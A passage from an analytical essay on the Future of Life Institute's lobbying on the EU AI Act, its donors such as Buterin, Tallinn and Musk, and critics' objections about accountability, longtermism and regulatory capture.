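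FLI could probably have opened its Brussels office without Buterin's gift. Mark Brakel joined in May 2021, the same month Buterin gave away the tokens, so FLI had presumably started recruiting before the gift. FLI also received about $4.6 million in cash that year, enough to fund nine years of EU advocacy at the 2024 rate. The gift made more difference to FLI's later work. FLI's spending rose from less than half a million dollars in 2020 to $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants.

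In 2021 FLI paid The Future Society $120,000 for "advocacy around the EU AI Act", according to the tax filing. This was several times what FLI had declared for its own EU lobbying the year before. Both organisations were then among the ten signatories of the joint letter of October 2022. The Future Society had its own staff and views on AI policy and might well have signed anyway, but an MEP reading the letter had no way of knowing about the grant.

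### A foreign organisation with private money

Critics of FLI's funding worry that a few wealthy people can buy influence over public policy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make a version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch. They name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy and complain of a "general encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy. Their detailed example comes from the US, where a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI. They describe no similar link between FLI and anyone drafting the AI Act.

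FLI replies on its finances page that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It says its five-member board makes sure its positions fit its mission, and that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Buterin's later public criticism of FLI supports the claim about his role, since he would have had little need to criticize it publicly if he controlled it.

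But FLI's answer covers only who controls it, and the objection is also about accountability. FLI has no voting membership. The five directors in its 2024 tax filing are the five people the EA Forum lists as its founders in 2014, and two of them, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, are married to each other. A charity that depends on many small donations has to keep its donors' support. According to an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute page, FLI raised about $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and spent $17 million, so it could have continued its work on the AI Act even if all its supporters had disliked it.

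The complaint that FLI is foreign is weaker. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the US government lobbied on the same articles. Although FLI has an American address, Tallinn is Estonian, Brakel is Dutch and Tegmark grew up in Sweden. A rule that kept foreign organisations out of EU lawmaking would also have excluded FLI's largest opponents. Limits on private money would likewise have affected companies more than FLI, since companies had many more meetings. The objection better supports stricter disclosure by everyone, including of grants like the one to The Future Society.

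### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Tallinn and Musk both had money in the industry that FLI wanted to regulate. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in May 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, a month before FLI joined the EU register. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and set up a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

FLI has changed its account of Tallinn's role. It wrote on the earlier version of its finances page that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version describes him as a director like the other four, bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules, and adds that no other donor influences FLI's positions. The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one was franker. FLI now also names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies whose money it refuses, though that rule covers only gifts from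 the companies and does not stop a director from owning shares in one.

In July 2023 FLI asked for rules that would, on the whole, have burdened Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that Tallinn's investment in the company shaped FLI's position on the AI Act. Brakel and Uuk thought that Parliament's rules for foundation models would miss Anthropic's Claude, and asked the negotiators to extend them to all general-purpose systems. They also wanted outside inspection, which would have taken Anthropic time and money. FLI's request for customer checks is more likely to have suited the big developers, since OpenAI favoured them and Microsoft had proposed a version. But FLI was worried about misuse, and the checks are an obvious way to catch it, so Tallinn's stake isn't needed to explain the request.

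Musk's case is different because he signed the pause letter in the same month that he set up xAI. A six-month halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up, which is a fair reason to doubt his motives. But his stake in xAI does little to explain FLI's demands on the AI Act. FLI had published most of them in 2021 and 2022, before xAI existed, and they contained no exception that would have covered the company.

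FLI has also criticised both men's companies. According to its 2024 annual report, it asked independent experts to assess six AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, for an index. The panel found significant deficiencies at all six. The assessment came after the AI Act was finished, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier lobbying, but one would not expect it from an organisation protecting its donors' investments.

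### Present harms and the pause letter

In the spring of 2023 AlgorithmWatch explained why it would not support FLI's pause letter. Its founder, Matthias Spielkamp, said that horror scenarios were "designed to distract us" from harm that AI was already doing, and called the risk of systems getting out of control extremely unrealistic. The harms AlgorithmWatch listed included discrimination, breaches of privacy, exploited workers in poorer countries, energy use and the flood of convincing fake images and news. Angela Müller, its head of policy, said companies had already invested billions, so a six-month break would not undo the effects of systems already in use.

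In the same statement, AlgorithmWatch demanded that the AI Act regulate general-purpose AI. It endorsed the brief by researchers at the AI Now Institute, DAIR and elsewhere, including the recommendation that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Three months later, FLI asked the negotiators to delete such an exemption. On the main question, AlgorithmWatch and FLI agreed that developers should have duties, not only their customers.

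They differed more on how to check a model. The brief warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" and called for wide consultation on better ones. FLI wanted a notified body to certify each system before release. If nobody yet knows how to test a general model well, a certificate might reassure people without making them safer. FLI's 2022 claim that outside assessment would "guarantee" accuracy and security shows how that could happen. This criticism was more useful to the negotiators than the one about distraction, although AlgorithmWatch did not direct it at FLI.

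FLI's position papers don't fit the charge that it distracted officials from present harms. They focus on harms that existing systems had already done, such as bias and leaks of personal data, rather than on extinction. A critic could reply that FLI chose these examples for their appeal in Brussels and cared more about other things. That may be true, but FLI would still have been drawing officials' attention to present harms.

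The charge has more force against the pause letter, in which FLI asked about the loss of control of civilisation and which got far more press than any of FLI's papers. Spielkamp assumed that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other, but attention to both seems to have risen in Parliament that spring. The MEPs who answered the letter promised rules for foundation models, and the rules Parliament adopted covered fundamental rights, the environment and democracy as well as safety.

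The final law gives the critics a better argument. GPT-3 produced most of the harms in FLI's 2022 papers, yet a model of its size is not subject to the law's strictest duties. A legislator who cared mainly about bias would probably have set a different threshold. But FLI had not asked for this threshold either, so the Council and the Commission are more responsible for the result than FLI is.

AlgorithmWatch called warnings about the end of humanity "devoid of any foundation" in 2023, but later moderated its view. In 2025, Loi and colleagues wrote that AlgorithmWatch took long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but they objected to AGI getting most of the attention while existing models already needed regulating.

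### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a central moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Stronger versions hold that effects on the far future should usually outweigh effects on people alive today. Loi and colleagues use the stronger definition, which is easier to attack, but many longtermists hold only the weaker view.

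They mainly criticize a calculation. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future and some policy would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷, or ten million lives saved on average. A law that protected one million job applicants from discrimination would look minor beside it. But if the policy reduced the risk by only one in a billion, the result would be ten thousand lives, and the comparison would look quite different. Nobody can measure which reduction is right, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Loi and colleagues call this false precision, since the arithmetic is exact but the result depends on a guess.

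Loi and colleagues also object that the method leaves no room for rights, which on many moral views cannot be traded against a large enough benefit to somebody else. They add that it may favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. Human rights abuses, for example, might slowly weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat. Loi and colleagues think this is about as plausible a route to disaster as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it much less attention. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

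Longtermists can answer that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't remove it, and that governments also have to act on uncertain estimates about pandemics and nuclear war. They also don't need to count astronomical numbers of future people to justify working to prevent extinction, because a one per cent chance of everyone now alive being killed would already be a very large risk.

FLI had ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy funded it, Uuk had worked with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and Brakel and Uuk answered questions about their EU work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The financial link was small, though. The EA Forum puts Open Philanthropy's total support at $1.9 million, less than 0.3% of the recorded value of Buterin's gift. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a post on the forum, gives effective altruists some credit for his 2021 donations.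 Commenters questioned how much difference effective altruists had made, and one found it funny that such a huge donation "basically happened by accident".

Longtermism is harder to find in what FLI asked for. Article 4a, its main proposal of 2022, gave developers duties because a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it, and because the companies building those products cannot fix it. Neither reason depends on concern for the far future. Longtermism's influence is easier to see in the July 2023 paper, with its warnings about biological weapons and systems that pursue the wrong goals. It may also explain why FLI cared about general-purpose AI early, though FLI's beliefs about the far future don't determine whether its amendments were good.

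Loi and colleagues also argue that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. But eight groups working on digital rights or civil liberties signed the joint letter of October 2022 with FLI, and they agreed on who should have which duties without settling anything about future generations. Loi and colleagues suggest that longtermists choose risks that don't threaten AI companies' business. FLI's request for an inspection before every release did threaten that business, and large developers opposed much weaker rules.

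### Do strict rules favour large firms?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than smaller competitors, so costly rules may protect them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a version of this argument to Tegmark on X in October 2023. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation for their own benefit, and said Tegmark was giving ammunition to people who wanted to restrict open AI research. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing its models for others to download and would have gained from lighter rules on such releases. AlgorithmWatch also worried about monopoly, but it was writing about the cost of developing models and the effects of a pause, and it wanted stricter rules for developers.

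Google and Microsoft both lobbied in Brussels against the Council's rules for general-purpose AI, which gives some reason to doubt the argument that FLI's articles benefited them.

Still, a company can oppose a rule even if it would hurt its smaller rivals more. Suppose an outside assessment cost €1 million per model. Google would barely notice, but Mistral would have had to spend nearly 1% of the €105 million it raised in 2023 on each model it released. FLI's draft articles had no exemption for small or open-source developers, and volunteers who give a model away have no revenue to pay an assessor. The customer checks FLI proposed in 2023 had no exception for open-source models either. LeCun's worry fits FLI's texts quite well on these points.

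FLI argued the reverse, that leaving developers out of the Act would hurt small firms. The two claims are about different companies, since duties for developers help a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model but burden one that trains its own. In 2022 Europe had many small firms building on others' models and hardly any training their own, so FLI's case was stronger then than after Mistral arrived. The final Act reduces the conflict by reserving the costly duties for the most capable models and exempting most open-source ones from some of the paperwork.

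### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he no longer agreed with FLI's direction. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026), a trade news report on the post, gives his account of the gift. He had split half of the Shiba Inu tokens he received between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. He thought there would be too few buyers for FLI to raise more than $10 million to $25 million, but it raised about $500 million. This roughly matches FLI's tax filing, in which the recorded value of the gift minus that year's losses on sales is about $542 million.

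Buterin said FLI had shown him a plan for research on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and later made an "internal pivot" to political advocacy. He worried that large-scale, well-funded political action could cause a backlash and solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile". He preferred technical defences, and contrasted FLI's approach with his own recent funding of $40 million for open-source security hardware and pandemic detection.

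The complaint fits FLI's later growth better than its work on the AI Act. FLI was already lobbying the Commission in June 2020, eleven months before the gift, and its Brussels team had only two or three people while Parliament and the Council were drafting their positions. It published its proposals, and an elected parliament and 27 governments rejected several of them. Buterin's fear of central control does apply to one rejected proposal, the customer checks, which would have made developers police how other companies used their models. That would have been very hard to reconcile with the open-source technology he favours.

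Buterin also reported that FLI made the change because it believed AGI was coming quickly and that only faster, more direct action could counter lobbying by large technology companies. FLI does not discuss his criticism on its finances page, which includes audited figures for 2025. It still calls him its largest donor "by far" and describes the gift as unconditional, which it regards as proof of its independence. The lack of conditions also means that neither Buterin, who provided most of FLI's money, nor the Europeans whose laws it was trying to change had a say in how FLI used it.
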